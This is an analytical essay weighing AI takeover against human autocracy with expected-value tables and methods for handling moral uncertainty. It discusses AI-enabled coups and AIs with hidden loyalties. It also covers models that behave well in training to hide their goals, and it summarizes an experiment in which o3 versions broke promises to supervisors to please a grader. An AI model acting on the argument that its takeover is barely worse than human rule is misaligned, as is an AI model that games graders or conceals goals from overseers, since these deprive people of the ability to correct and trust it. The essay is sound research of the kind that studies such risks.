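Suppose one person in 1,000 holds the right view and would devote everything they controlled to it. By the standards of that view, what everyone else does is worth nothing. We can either pick one person at random to rule the universe or divide its resources equally among everybody, with no trade afterwards.

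On a linear view, the random ruler has a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a best feasible future, so the expected value is 0.001. If resources are divided equally instead, people with the right view control a thousandth of them and use them perfectly, which is worth 0.001 for certain. Equal division is less risky, but only expected value matters on a linear view, so the two options are equally good.

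Now suppose the right view is easily satisfied, so that even a ten-thousandth of the universe is enough to get very close to the limit on value. The random ruler is still worth 0.001, but an equal division is worth almost 1. More generally, if n people chosen at random share power equally, the expected value depends on the chance that at least one of them holds the right view, which is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

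| People sharing power | Expected value, linear view | Expected value, easily satisfied view |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | nearly 1 |

A ruling clique of ten is therefore hardly better than a lone dictator on either view. If AI takeover is worth 0, the loss ratio for a lone ruler is 1 / 0.999, or about 1.001, in both columns. So AI takeover could be barely worse than human autocracy even on an easily satisfied view, if nearly all rulers would leave nothing of value. This is hard to believe, because rulers should often satisfy such a view by accident. If half of the other rulers did so, H would be about 0.5 and the loss ratio would be about 2.

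These results depend on several assumptions besides the one-in-1,000 figure. People who seize power aren't a random sample. An equal division might not last, and a majority could ban things that only a minority values. The calculation also treats resources as equally useful in small and large amounts, and leaves out trade and deliberate harm.

On a linear view, allowing trade would make an equal division worth more than the random ruler, instead of the same. People whose wants are modest or local would sell their claims to distant galaxies cheaply, and people with linear views would buy them. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess, very roughly, that a group's share of the people with roughly linear preferences might be ten times its share of everyone. If linear views of all kinds ended up sharing the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers, the right view would get about 1% of them instead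 of 0.1%. An equal division would then be worth 0.01, ten times as much as the random ruler, but it would still lose 99% of the achievable value.

After that, trade between people with different linear views may add little. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that if two people each own a galaxy, and make both galaxies almost perfect by both their standards, each has only doubled what they had. For a hundredfold gain, a hundred people would need to find something nearly ideal on a hundred different views.

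Much larger gains are possible if everyone cares at least slightly about the same thing. Imagine a million people who own a galaxy each. Each person values a galaxy full of copies of themselves 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of flourishing strangers, and doesn't care about anyone else's copies. Acting alone, they all make copies. If they agree to fill every galaxy with flourishing strangers instead, each person gets a million galaxies that they value a thousandth as much, which is 1,000 times better for them than one galaxy of copies. A single ruler with the same preferences who owned all million galaxies would fill every one with copies of himself.

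In this example, the ruler is no more selfish than his subjects. He creates nothing they value because he has nobody to make a deal with. If the right view recommends flourishing strangers, his future is worth close to 0 and the shared one close to 1, even on a linear view.

This result depends on stopping people from free-riding. Each owner would most like to go on copying themselves while everybody else keeps the agreement. Forethought thinks voluntary contracts probably wouldn't prevent this, so the best solution may be a government that taxes everyone. What people share might also be worthless, or even cruel. And if people spend a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goods whatever the price, as much present behaviour suggests, coordination doesn't raise the total. A single ruler would then give the same fraction as anybody else.

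A lone ruler might also act as if he had partners if he believed that the universe contains many decision-makers who think as he does, and treated his own choice as evidence about theirs. Choosing a future of flourishing strangers would then be evidence that the others were choosing the same, which could make it the better option even by his selfish standards. This is an unusual case, because he would have to accept a controversial theory of rational choice and be willing to let it decide how whole galaxies are used.

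Dividing power creates a serious danger that a single ruler avoids. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over some of his resources. He loses those resources if he gives in, and the animals suffer if he refuses and she carries out the threat. People with the right moral view may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their share to those who do. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't studied the problem closely and that very little public work on it exists, partly because writing about threats might encourage them.

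They calculate that if people spent 1% of all resources carrying out threats, the future would lose only about two percentage points of its value on a view that weighs goods and bads equally. On a view that weighs bads 100 times as heavily, the future would be worse than extinction. But their calculation assumes that the other 99% goes to good uses, and in the one-in-1,000 case without trade, only 0.1% does. Even if goods and bads weigh equally, threats that used 1% of resources to cause the worst possible harm would then reduce the value of an equal division to 0.001 − 0.01 = −0.009. Rule by a randomly chosen person would be better, since it would still be worth 0.001 if that person had no taste for cruelty. An AI that had defeated all its rivals would also have nobody left on Earth to threaten, so both kinds of takeover have this advantage of undivided power.

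## What would those who actually seize power value?

Unlike a person chosen at random, whoever takes over must have been willing and able to seize power. Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought compares the kind of human who would do this with the kind of AI that would. He leans towards thinking that AI takeover would be less bad than human takeover.

Davidson first compares the average AI with the average person. Evolution often rewarded our ancestors for being selfish or cruel when they could get away with it, and people still benefit from behaving badly when nobody is watching. AI developers choose what to reward, and they can monitor an AI's actions, and even its thinking, much more closely than a society can monitor its members. He described the AI systems of early 2025 as "really nice and ethical", and he expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly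 chosen person would.

### A better average can produce a worse ruler

We know a fair amount about how human values vary. Most people want happiness, love, games and friendship, though some also want awful things. We know much less about the values of future AIs, so the range of possibilities is wider and includes more extreme cases. Those cases matter if only minds with bad values seize power.

Davidson illustrates this with a graph, and made-up numbers show how it works. Suppose every mind has a score for how good its values are. Humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, and any mind that scores below −2 will seize power if it can. About 2% of humans and 16% of AIs score that low. Those humans average −2.4 and those AIs average −3.6. So the AIs that seize power have worse values on average than the humans who do, even though the average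 AI has better values than the average human.

Davidson then objects that whether someone seizes power depends less on what they ultimately want than on whether they respect the law and other people's freedom. An AI that cared only about results would want power to achieve them, even if the results were good. Developers try to prevent this by making AIs "corrigible", meaning willing to let people correct them or switch them off. A takeover would show that this part of the training had failed, but it would be weaker evidence that the AI also had bad values, because corrigibility might be difficult to train for separate reasons.

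To include this in the example, suppose that the 2% of humans and 16% of AIs with the most contempt for rules seize power. The result then depends on the correlation between contempt for rules and bad values. A correlation of 0 means that the two are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 gives the original example.

| Correlation between contempt for rules and bad values | Average score of humans who seize power | Average score of AIs that seize power |
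|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1 | −2.4 | −3.6 |

If the correlation is the same for humans and AIs, the AIs that take over are better than the humans when it is below about 0.45 and worse when it is above that. But the correlation may be higher for humans. Davidson thinks a takeover should lower our opinion of the AI's values only moderately, while the humans who would seize power might be an exceptionally bad group. With a correlation of 0.3 for AIs and 0.6 for humans, the averages would be −0.4 for AIs and −1.4 for humans, so the human ruler would be clearly worse.

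Nobody has measured either correlation. The example also puts all values on one scale from bad to good, which probably suits humans better than AIs. Davidson expects AIs to care about things that humans would recognise, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AIs learn. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where Davidson had posted the Forethought essay, objected that neural networks often learn goals their trainers never intended, such as identifying rulers in images instead of tumours. Another pointed out that humans can still understand an unintended goal. The first commenter accepted this but expected the goals of more complex systems to be harder to describe in human terms, though they admitted they had no strong evidence. A goal can also be easy to understand and still be worthless, such as making as many paperclips as possible.

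### Who would the human be?

Past dictators needed thousands of people to obey them. Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups describes how advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief. In the rush to keep up with a rival country, people might never settle what the robots should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might instead rely on AI systems with hidden loyalties, as the fictional Dr Reeves did.

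A small group might also keep the most capable AI for itself. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could run millions or billions of copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The group could use these copies to design new weapons, hack into robots the army had already deployed, or plan a more traditional coup. It might not need to control most of the armed forces, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

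The people most likely to stage such a coup are therefore leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Davidson suspects that anyone who carried one out would be self-obsessed and high in the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). Like Habryka, he adds that a ruler who already had everything would have less reason to behave badly.

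Wei Dai, who has written about AI and the long-run future for many years, doubts that AI-enabled rulers would be selected for bad values as strongly as past dictators were. Taking power with AI might require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate people, but more technical foresight and more appreciation of the stakes. He thinks it is unclear whether such a ruler would have worse values than the average person, whose values he rates fairly low. He considers it wrong to compare such a ruler with an ideal one, who would have better values than almost any ruler.

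The strength of the selection probably depends on how the ruler gets power. A head of state has already had to defeat political rivals, but the head of an AI company could make the company's AI secretly loyal to them without spending decades doing that. Forethought suggests that leaders might consider seizing power only if they saw a clear opportunity. The easier a coup is, the less unusual a person has to be to attempt one. But the person must still be willing to take power from everyone else, probably by deceiving close colleagues, so it would be surprising if character made no difference.

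If people could take power by stealing an AI, those who did would tend to be worse people. One commenter on Davidson's post imagined a company that, for safety reasons, doesn't let its AI do AI research but fails to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Whoever ended up in control would be someone willing and able to steal from a large company or the US government. The commenter thought the typical result would be worse than a typical AI takeover. With good security, the people in control of the most advanced AI would probably be much better, while an AI that took over would still be one willing to scheme against humans.

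### Cruelty and blunders

Davidson expects an AI ruler to be less sadistic and vengeful than a human one, because an AI with alien goals would have no reason to hurt people for its own satisfaction, and developers will try not to reward cruelty in training. A commenter on the Forethought essay listed many reasons people want others to suffer, including religious dogma, envy, ideas of justice and the wish to preserve a hierarchy. Making humans suffer doesn't help achieve most goals, so an AI would probably not do it as a means to something else.

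Another commenter replied that almost no competent human wants humanity to go extinct, whereas an AI with unpredictable goals might well cause extinction. But no human has ever had enough power to test the claim about humans. Hitler protected his inner circle while pursuing genocide, but he needed their cooperation. One participant thought Hitler might have killed more than 95% of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he preferred.

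The commenter who had raised extinction answered that, beyond their physical needs, most of what people want involves other people, such as being loved or feared, and imitations might not satisfy them. The reply was that AIs could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so an uncaring dictator might replace his companions too. It's not clear that needing other people would make a ruler much safer, because one who keeps people alive to enjoy their fear could be worse than one who doesn't need them at all.

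Davidson also considers competence "a very big deal". An AI able to defeat humanity would have to be extremely clever, so it would be less likely than a human ruler to make a disastrous mistake afterwards, such as mishandling a threat or a technology that could destroy civilisation. He accepts that a human ruler who followed AI advice could do equally well. Suppose human autocracy is worth 0.8 on an easygoing view and AI takeover is worth 0, so the loss ratio is 5. If the ruler has a 20% chance of making a mistake that ends civilisation, the ruler's future is worth 0.64 on average and the ratio falls to 2.8. On a fussy view that values the ruler's future at 0.001, the same risk changes the ratio by less than 0.1%.

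### What a takeover would reveal about the AI

Some readers thought that Davidson's arguments supported the opposite conclusion. One wrote that the arguments made human takeover seem better in expectation, though with significant uncertainty. An important reason is that a takeover would be evidence about how hard it is to give an AI good values.

The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger commented that Davidson is right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. The difficulty of alignment affects both the chance that AIs take over and the values they have if they do. Suppose there is an 80% chance that alignment is easy. If it is easy, AIs take over 5% of the time and create a future worth 0.5 when they do. If it is hard, they take over 60% of the time and leave nothing of value. Before we know whether AIs will take over, the expected value of AI rule is 0.4. But three quarters of takeovers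 happen when alignment is hard, so given that a takeover has happened, the expected value is only 0.125.

This partly undermines Davidson's distinction between failing to make an AI corrigible and failing to give it good values. If a single difficulty causes both failures, contempt for rules and bad values will be more closely correlated in AIs than he expects.

Hubinger's main worry was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. He expected developers to rely on it much more, which would make alignment harder. Another commenter disagreed that this would change the overall outlook, arguing that an AI's values depend mostly on its training data, which developers choose.

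A more pessimistic reply was that we would learn nothing new about an AI's values from its taking over. On this view, any sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because behaving badly would reduce its chance of achieving them. We therefore could not tell good goals from bad ones by how AIs behaved in training.

For someone deciding whether to work on alignment, the AI takeovers that matter may be those that a little extra work could prevent, rather than the typical one. Another commenter suggested comparing a world where developers just barely failed to align AI with one where they just barely succeeded. A nearly aligned AI is more likely to have kept some human values, so these takeovers would be less bad than the average one, and their loss ratio would be closer to 1, or below it.

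### How nice are the AIs now?

Davidson saw a weakness in his own premise. The systems he called nice had learned to be helpful, harmless and honest partly because developers rewarded them for seeming so. Later systems would spend far more of their training on tasks such as programming, where a computer gives the reward automatically. That could give them a drive to make progress every minute, use resources efficiently, and avoid anything the task doesn't require. He thought an AI with these drives was more likely to use the future for something with almost no value, although he still expected it to keep some of its earlier kindness.

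*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether this kind of training makes a model pursue a high score instead of what its developers want. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the automatic grader rewards the right behaviour, so the researchers gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing tasks at all costs and leaders at OpenAI who valued honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

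The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in the same reinforcement-learning run, which aimed to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

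The late version seems very honest from the 9% alone, but its honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. The same tendency increased, on average, across 14 coding evaluations of trivial style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. When the documents instead presented a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law, the results changed comparatively little over the run.

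This doesn't show how a finished product would behave, since the versions of o3 had no safety training and most of the tests involved programming. Reinforcement learning on automatically graded tasks also doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the blogger vigji tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after such training, and did not find the effect. But newer models show signs of something similar. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed awareness of a grader in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

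A trait can spread in training even if nobody meant to reward it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this using the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which shows that a trait becomes more common if it tends to occur alongside success. Suppose 10% of a model's answers show some trait and earn an average reward of 0.8, while the others earn 0.6. If each round of training makes answers more common in proportion to their reward, the trait will appear in 13% of answers after one round and 66% after ten. Real training is messier than this example. Good traits could also spread in the same way.

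Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training will favour strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards can help in every task, while a trick for one programming task earns a reward only there. In the simple mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can likewise come to dominate even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is diverse enough.

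These findings weaken Davidson's argument that AIs will have good values because developers reward good behaviour. They support his own worry about automated tasks, and the reply that good behaviour in training may be weak evidence of what an AI wants. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that pleases the grader only to protect some other goal would have no reason to continue once nobody could correct it. A model that wanted reward for its own sake might take control of whatever produces the reward. In either case the AI could waste the universe, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would be sadistic. The experiments are therefore a reason to expect the value left under AI takeover to be closer to 0, but no reason to expect it to be far below 0.

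### Could unaligned AIs be worth as much as we are?

Matthew Barnett argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024) that total utilitarians have no clear reason to think a future shaped by unaligned AIs would be worse than one shaped by human preferences, because total utilitarianism gives human happiness no special weight.

An AI with a pointless goal might still be conscious and enjoy achieving it. Barnett doesn't think a person's desire for a luxury watch is in itself much worthier than an AI's desire for a paperclip, but satisfying either could make a conscious being happy. He also doubts that consciousness is rare, since it seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm. Because AIs learn from huge amounts of human writing, he expects even unaligned ones to share many human concepts and have preferences somewhat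 like ours.

Barnett also thinks that humans are not very good at creating what utilitarians value. Few people are total utilitarians, and most want comfort and wealth mainly for themselves and their families. Apart from having children, they usually create conscious beings to use them, as when they breed animals for meat. They might also preserve natural land where an AI would build data centres full of conscious minds. Barnett expects that in either future, the number of conscious AIs would depend mostly on whether conscious or unconscious ones could produce goods and services more cheaply. He concludes that alignment work might be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian, though it is clearly valuable for anyone who cares especially about the human species or the people alive now.

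But conscious workers might be miserable. An AI that needed them would not necessarily have more reason to make them happy than a factory farmer has to make chickens happy. Also, if the best uses of resources are far better than ordinary ones, happiness that arises as a by-product of work will be worth little compared with happiness that someone creates on purpose. A small group of altruists could then matter more than everyone else's consumption. This is a strong reason to prefer a free human society to AI takeover, since the society would probably contain some altruists, but a weaker reason to prefer human autocracy, where nearly everything depends on whether one person is an altruist.

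Barnett's comparison is with a world where AIs serve human preferences in general, not with a dictatorship. But if he is right that selfish consumption would dominate even in that world, it could easily dominate under a single ruler. Human autocracy and AI takeover would then keep similar amounts of value, so the retained-value ratio, and not just the loss ratio, would be close to 1. This parity is stronger than a narrow target can provide, and it doesn't require good futures to be rare.

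### When a ruler's character changes the ratio

Suppose that whoever seizes power is decent, indifferent or cruel, and that an indifferent ruler leaves nothing of value. A human ruler has a 5% chance of being cruel, and an AI has a 0.1% chance. In the first case, a human has a 60% chance of being decent and an AI has a 30% chance. In the second, these two chances are swapped, as Davidson's argument might suggest.

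A decent ruler creates a future worth 0.001 on a fussy linear view, 0.8 on an easygoing view, and 0.5 on a view that counts bads separately and puts no limit on them. On the linear view a cruel ruler's future is worth about 0, because his victims occupy a tiny part of the universe. It is worth −1 on the easygoing view and −100 on the view that counts bads separately. These are the resulting loss ratios:

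| View | Human more likely to be decent | AI more likely to be decent |
|---|---|---|
| Fussy, linear | 1.0003 | 0.9997 |
| Easygoing | 1.34 | 0.64 |
| Bads separate, with no limit | 0.17 | 0.14 |

On the fussy linear view, it hardly matters whether human rulers or AIs are more likely to be decent, because ordinary decency keeps so little of the achievable value. Evidence would change the ratio much only if it showed that one of them was likely to do something exceptionally good. On the easygoing view, which of them is more likely to be decent determines which outcome is worse, so Davidson's argument and the evidence about how training shapes AIs matter far more on this view.

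The linear result depends on cruelty staying local, as Habryka assumes. One reader of the Forethought essay expected conditions to be worst in the places a dictator saw directly, and most of the universe to be pretty good. Another reader disagreed because many people have ugly beliefs about how whole societies should live. If a ruler imposed such beliefs on every galaxy, the value of the future could be far below 0 even on a linear view.

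When bads count separately and have no limit, the small chance of cruelty matters most. Human autocracy is worse in both columns, even though in the first column the human is twice as likely as the AI to be decent. The two losses in that column would be equal only if the chance of a cruel human ruler fell from 5% to 0.25%.

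## What if one is unsure which kind of view is right?

Someone might give a one-third chance to a linear view, on which nearly every ordinary future scores close to zero, and a two-thirds chance to bounded views on which ordinary good futures are highly valuable. These views imply very different loss ratios. An obvious way to combine the views is to average each outcome's value across them, weighting each view by its probability of being correct. This is also the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts.

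### Averaging needs a common unit

The gamble test measures how much better one outcome is than another by the standards of a single view, but it can't be used to compare a unit of value on one view with a unit on another. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, 2020) gives the example of halving people's average wellbeing in order to quadruple the population. This is wrong on average utilitarianism, but on total utilitarianism it would be wrong not to do it. We can't work out from either theory which mistake is worse.

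The answer can depend entirely on the population size at which we assume the stakes are the same on the total and average theories. If we assume they are the same in a world with only one person, then in the real world, with billions of people, nearly every decision about population matters far more on the total theory. We would then almost always follow the total theory, even if we thought the average theory was much more likely to be true. If we instead assume the stakes are the same in worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ people, we would almost always follow the average theory.

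Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate the same problem in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* with three utilitarian views, each with a one-third chance of being correct:

| Future | Linear | Bounded above and below | Bounded above only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |

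The average score for common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8) / 3 ≈ 0.533, which makes this utopia slightly worse than a 54% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. But averaging the scores assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill call that assumption entirely arbitrary. The numbers 0 and 1 were only a convenient way to write down each view's scale.

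The same assumption affects the comparison between the two takeovers. Suppose that AI takeover leaves A = 0.0001 and human autocracy leaves H = 0.001 on the linear view, and that A = 0.1 and H = 0.7 on both bounded views. With equal weights,

A = (0.0001 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 ≈ 0.067

H = (0.001 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 ≈ 0.467

loss ratio = (1 − 0.067) / (1 − 0.467) ≈ 1.75.

Now suppose that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is a hundred times as important on the linear view as on either bounded view. The linear losses, 0.9999 and 0.999, then count a hundredfold:

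loss ratio = (100 × 0.9999 + 0.9 + 0.9) / (100 × 0.999 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 101.79 / 100.5 ≈ 1.01.

Changing the unit makes the two losses almost equal, even though nobody has changed their mind about either takeover or about how likely each view is to be true.

### The size of the universe

Moorhouse and MacAskill reject the method of fixing extinction at 0 and the best feasible future at 1 for every view, because it makes a view's influence depend on how large we believe the universe to be. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the universe was far larger than they had thought. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that this made the part we could affect look more than a billion times larger. On a linear view, the best feasible future then looked more than a billion times better, so the score of anything of a fixed size, such as saving a million lives, fell to less than a billionth of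 what it had been. Someone using this method would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its former weight in decisions about such things. It seems absurd for a view to lose nearly all its influence because more turned out to be at stake.

The alternative also has an odd consequence. If we keep the value of a happy life fixed, the discovery makes the best feasible future a billion times more important on the linear view. If the ruler and the AI would each still achieve the same share of that larger value, the loss ratio in the example would fall from 1.75 to about 1.0009, the figure for the linear view alone. An astronomical observation could therefore make the two takeovers almost equally bad in the eyes of someone who still thought a linear view only one-third likely.

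Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a possible argument for giving linear views very little say in what we do. Before learning anything about the world, people with linear views would want most of their influence in universes where they could create the most value, perhaps an infinite amount. To get it, they might trade away their influence in a small universe like ours. In a comment on *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, Wei Dai raised the closely related question of whether our universe's potential is too small to care about, and called it a central open problem for theories of moral uncertainty. The trade is hard to assess because nobody ever made it and it isn't clear why we should honour it.

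### Other ways to set the unit

Another method assumes that the gap between the worst and best feasible futures is equally important on every view. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use the case of Sophie, who has 1% confidence in a theory that absolutely forbids lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism. On her utilitarian theory, the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad on the theory that forbids it as creating ten billion lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Sophie therefore shouldn't lie to a murderer at her door to save her family.

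Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively favour equalising the variance instead, to give equally likely views equal influence. Variance measures how widely a view's scores are spread around their average, so this method depends on all the possible outcomes and not just the two extremes. It also needs a probability for each outcome. They suggest using a person's "fundamental prior", roughly what that person would have believed before seeing any evidence, so that the units don't change as the person learns more.

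Suppose one possible future in 10,000 is the best feasible one and one in 10,000 is the worst, while the rest are split evenly between extinction and common-sense utopia. On the linear view, nearly all of these futures score almost exactly zero, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.014. On the view with both limits, it is 0.40. To make the two standard deviations equal, we multiply the linear scores by about 28. On the view with no lower limit, the rare terrible futures raise the standard deviation to about 100, so we divide its scores by 250 to match.

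Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest comparing views in pairs. The linear view and the view bounded only above both count bads without limit, so it seems natural to assume they agree about how bad the worst feasible future is. That future scores −1 on the linear view and −10,000 on the view bounded only above, so we multiply the linear scores by 10,000. The two bounded views agree about every choice between good futures, so their scores stay the same. The linear view therefore counts 10,000 times as much as either bounded view.

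This pairwise method depends on the views sharing a judgement about suffering. A total utilitarian who puts a cap on goods probably shares that judgement with other total utilitarians, while someone who reached an easygoing view by thinking about freedom might not. But matching the views on common-sense utopia instead would give a similar result, because 0.8 is 8,000 times 0.0001.

The table applies each method to the two takeovers. The last column allows for a small chance that the human ruler, but not the AI, creates the worst feasible future, and shows how large that chance would have to be for the two takeovers to be equally bad.

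| What the views agree about | Weight of the linear view relative to the view with both limits | Loss ratio | Chance of the worst future that makes the outcomes equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap from extinction to best | 1 | 1.75 | 0.01% |
| Gap from worst to extinction | 1 | 1.46 | 16% |
| Gap from worst to best | 1 | 1.46 | 13% |
| Variance | 28 | 1.02 | 0.9% |
| Pairwise judgements | 10,000 | 1.001 | 0.05% |

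The ratio of 1.75 in the top row is fragile because the score of −10,000 counts in full there. If a ruler had even a one-in-5,000 chance of creating the worst feasible future, human autocracy would be the greater loss. The two rows below scale down the view with no lower limit until it hardly matters, so human autocracy would become the greater loss only at a much higher risk of cruelty.

The variance result depends on the made-up probabilities. If the best and worst futures each had a one-in-100 chance, the linear view would count only three times as much as the view with both limits, and the loss ratio would be 1.18.

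Moorhouse and MacAskill found similarly large disagreements when they applied the methods to a choice between two strategies. A cautious strategy has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of eutopia and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious one has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. When they fixed the values of extinction and the best feasible future, the ambitious strategy was far worse than certain extinction. With equal variance, the cautious strategy was slightly better. With the pairwise method, the ambitious one was much better.

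They call such comparisons "very thorny" and avoid strong conclusions, but they find the variance and pairwise methods the most plausible of their kinds. Both methods give the linear view more weight when all the options are better than extinction. If these are the better methods, both support near-parity, though to very different degrees.

### The charge of fanaticism

Suppose someone is 99% confident in bounded views and 1% confident in the linear view. With the pairwise weight of 10,000, the loss ratio is still about 1.007. Even at 0.1% confidence in the linear view, it is only 1.06. This seems fanatical, because a theory the person thinks is almost certainly false determines the answer just by having enormous stakes.

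Cotton-Barratt and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone is 99.9999% sure of utilitarianism but gives the remaining 0.0001% to a theory on which lying is wrong unless it does as much good as saving 10¹⁰⁰ lives. If the two theories agree about the value of saving a life, this person should almost never lie, even to save billions of people.

They also consider the reply that theories, unlike people, can't be treated unfairly, and that if the stakes are higher on one theory, a good method should reflect that. We already accept this about ordinary risks, as when engineers spend a great deal to prevent an unlikely disaster. I'd resist the reply when a theory is almost impossible to believe and nobody can say how its units of value compare with those of its rivals.

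 That objection is weaker against someone who gives the linear view a one-in-three chance, since a theory that likely deserves a large say.

### Giving each view a share of influence

Some philosophers avoid the problem by limiting each view's influence to its chance of being correct. One attempt at this is the equal-variance method, which MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord call "variance voting" in their book *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They recommend it for theories that measure value precisely but have no common unit.

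A more literal version is the moral parliament, which Bostrom (2009) proposed as a metaphor. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops it in detail. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its chance of being correct, and the delegates bargain and then vote. They believe that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes, so even a large majority has a reason to offer concessions to a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, which avoids the risk of a lottery choosing something that almost every delegate opposes.

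Suppose a parliament has one linear delegate and one for each of the two bounded views, and it can cut either the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point or the chance of human autocracy by two. As before, assume that avoiding either outcome leads to a best feasible future. The linear delegate considers the work on autocracy almost twice as good. The other two prefer the work on takeover, because 1 × 0.9 is more than 2 × 0.3. Without a deal, the parliament votes two to one to work on takeover. Averaging the three views with equal weights favors work on autocracy instead, because the average loss from takeover is only 1.75 times the average loss from autocracy, and the parliament can cut the chance of autocracy by twice as much.

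The linear delegate might also concede this vote in exchange for a promise about distant galaxies, which the other delegates care little about. Multiplying all the linear scores by 10,000 wouldn't give that delegate any more votes.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) replace the parliament with a marketplace. Each theory's representative gets a share of a person's resources and can spend it or make deals with the others. In the example above, a third of the money would go to preventing autocracy and two thirds to preventing AI takeover, unless all three representatives preferred some other plan.

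Their example of such a deal involves a donor torn equally between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to have children. If each theory's representative spent half the money separately, one would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both would rather buy bed nets to protect children from malaria, so they agree to do that. The method measures each side's gain compared with having no deal, multiplies the gains, and picks the deal with the largest product. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten makes every product ten times as large and doesn't change which deal is best, so the two theories' scores don't need a common unit.

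These approaches have drawbacks. Newberry and Ord show that a parliament can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if three equally large groups rank the options differently. If it takes decisions one at a time, it may also make a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Considering all of a person's decisions together would solve this, but nobody could carry out the calculation. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that the same problem affects other methods that avoid comparing value between theories, including variance normalisation.

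Newberry and Ord also cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead that every way of handling uncertainty either is fanatical, letting tiny chances of enormous stakes dominate, is too timid about taking good risks, or produces circular preferences. Anyone who rejects near-parity because it relies on a fanatical method therefore has to accept one of the other two problems.

### How much weight near-parity needs

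With the values of A and H used here and a one-third chance for each view, the loss ratio falls below 1.1 only if the linear view counts about 12 times as much as each bounded view. If the units are equal, getting the same result requires about 85% confidence in the linear view. The two losses therefore stay nearly equal under uncertainty with the variance and pairwise methods, but not for someone who is undecided and gives the views equal units. A parliament or marketplace doesn't produce a single loss ratio, so most of its members can still treat AI takeover as three times as great a loss as human autocracy.

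Giving the linear view more weight also doesn't shrink the gap between the two takeovers. In the units of the bounded views, the differences between H and A sum to 1.2 when all three views count equally and to 1.29 when the linear view counts a hundredfold. The ratio of the two losses falls from 1.75 to 1.01 because the extra weight adds nearly the same huge loss to both takeovers. Even with that weight, the bounded views account for 93% of the gap.

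The loss ratio here also depends on the baseline. If the future without a takeover would be worth 0.08 on the linear view and 0.9 on the bounded ones, the ratio is 3.5 with equal weights and still 1.16 when the linear view gets 100 times as much weight.

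## What estimates exist, and do they change which outcome to prevent?

A few people have published estimates of the future's expected value under human or AI control. All are personal judgements, and several come from comments on internet forums. None directly compares AI takeover with human autocracy, so using them for that comparison requires further assumptions.

### The numbers

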